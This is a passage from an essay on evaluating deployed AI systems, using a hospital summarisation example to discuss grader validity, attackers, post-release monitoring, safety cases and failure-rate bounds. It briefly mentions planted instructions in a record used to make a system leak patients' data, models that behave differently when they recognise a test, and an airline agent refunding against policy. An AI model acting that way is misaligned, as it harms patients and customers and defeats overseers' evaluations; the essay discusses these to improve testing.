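Acceptance testing therefore depends on valid measures, which is the main weakness in the claim that it can replace a measurement science. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) observes that researchers treat benchmark scores, AI judges and checks on a system's logged actions as interchangeable signs of "success". An airline's AI agent that refunds a ticket against company policy has handled the customer's request and broken the rules, so whether it passes depends on which of these the grader notices. Writing down the criteria doesn't solve this. According to *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a verdict can follow the written criteria and still differ from the human judgment it stands in for. If the hospital's criteria ask for summaries that are both complete and short, for example, an AI grader may prefer the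 longer of two drafts and the doctor the shorter.

Still, the hospital has a much easier validity problem than someone measuring mathematical reasoning, because doctors can agree on whether a patient's record lists an allergy to penicillin.

### Uses nobody specified and users who attack

A general-purpose chatbot has no complete specification, because nobody can list everything it should and shouldn't do. Even the hospital's requirement has gaps, since a system could report every allergy correctly and still invent a diagnosis.

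The best reply is to test the deployment rather than the model. The hospital can fix the prompt, give the system one patient's record at a time, cut off its access to the web and send every draft to a doctor. The system then has a narrow job, and doctors can draw up a fairly complete list of the serious ways it could fail. This approach doesn't help a company that is about to release a general-purpose model to the public. It is also slow, because every new use needs its own profile and sample. Weidinger and colleagues object that ad hoc, case-by-case approaches rarely scale.

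Attackers are a harder problem because they do not follow the operational profile. An attacker needs only one sentence that makes a system reveal patients' records, and if ordinary users type that sentence once in 10 million requests, 30,000 random trials will almost certainly miss it. Narrowing the deployment also helps here, because a system that can open only one record cannot reveal the others. But an attacker could still put instructions into a document that ends up in that record, so the hospital also needs people who deliberately try to break the system. If they fail, the hospital still has no upper bound on the failure rate like the 3/n it gets from random trials.

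### Monitoring after release

A test before release can also go out of date or miss something about real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, argues for continued checks after release. Monitoring can confirm that a system works as expected in real conditions, track unforeseen outputs and reveal the effects of moving the system into a new setting. It also helps with models that recognize a test and may behave differently during it, because the cases come from real use.

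The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six kinds, from whether the system still works as intended to its large-scale effects on people, and it describes the methods as "nascent". Experts have not agreed on how often to monitor or how much of it to automate.

Monitoring builds up evidence slowly if people have to do the checking. A hospital that rereads five randomly chosen summaries a day checks 1,825 a year, and a year without a failure shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 600. Monitoring is better at catching sudden changes, and some of that work can be done cheaply. The benchmark *GardenBench* (2026) runs 11 small suites of everyday tasks daily to record changes in models' accuracy, cost and speed, including when a company alters a model after release. Its tasks don't use the hospital's notes, so a drop in its results is a reason to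 repeat the acceptance test, but the benchmark can't replace that test.

### Safety cases

When testing and monitoring can't show that a system's failure rate is low enough, engineers can add other evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases, along with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

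In the hospital's case, the argument could combine the system with the doctors who check its drafts. Suppose 3,000 clean trials show that the system omits an allergy in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries. The hospital then plants 60 omissions, and the doctors catch them all, which shows that they miss fewer than 1 in 20. If the two kinds of failure are independent, an omission gets past both in fewer than 1 in 20,000 summaries. Showing that directly would have taken 60,000 clean trials. (The confidence is somewhat lower, at about 90%, because either bound could be wrong.)

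The calculation depends heavily on the independence assumption, as it did for the voting programs. If the system's omissions occur mostly in long, complicated notes, and doctors miss half of the omissions in those notes, the combined rate could be 1 in 2,000. The hospital should therefore plant its errors in complicated notes.

A company's good record is weaker evidence than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has produced n successful products out of n. Starting from no prior knowledge, the probability that the next one also succeeds is

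(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After eight safe releases, the formula Littlewood and Strigini discuss gives a 90% probability that the next one will be safe. They think the formula is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones. That assumption is doubtful for AI, since companies release new models because they are different. Littlewood and Strigini expect a combination of evidence to justify more confidence than any single source, but they found it still fell short of what the most demanding applications require, often by several orders of magnitude.

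### Decisions that still need comparison

Acceptance tests suit decisions about a known system in a known place, such as whether to deploy, update or withdraw it. Practitioners interviewed in 2024 said benchmarks gave little help with these decisions. An acceptance test is also a case of what Koyejo calls a certificate, one that covers a single use.

A hospital choosing among 40 models can't afford 30,000 graded summaries for each. It would have to use benchmark rankings to choose two or three candidates, so it would still depend on somebody else's comparison. Developers also need comparisons to find out which training method works better, and they can't learn that from a pass mark that both methods clear.

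Records from live use are a poor substitute. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that an organisation can consistently record and accurately report a figure that still doesn't support a comparison. One hospital might log twice as many faulty summaries as another only because its doctors check more carefully.

Lawmakers may have to decide which models pose a systemic risk before anyone has settled on a use to test, which makes acceptance testing hard to apply. Forecasters can learn from an acceptance test only the date when systems first passed a particular mark. To measure how fast AI is improving, someone has to keep scores comparable across models and years.
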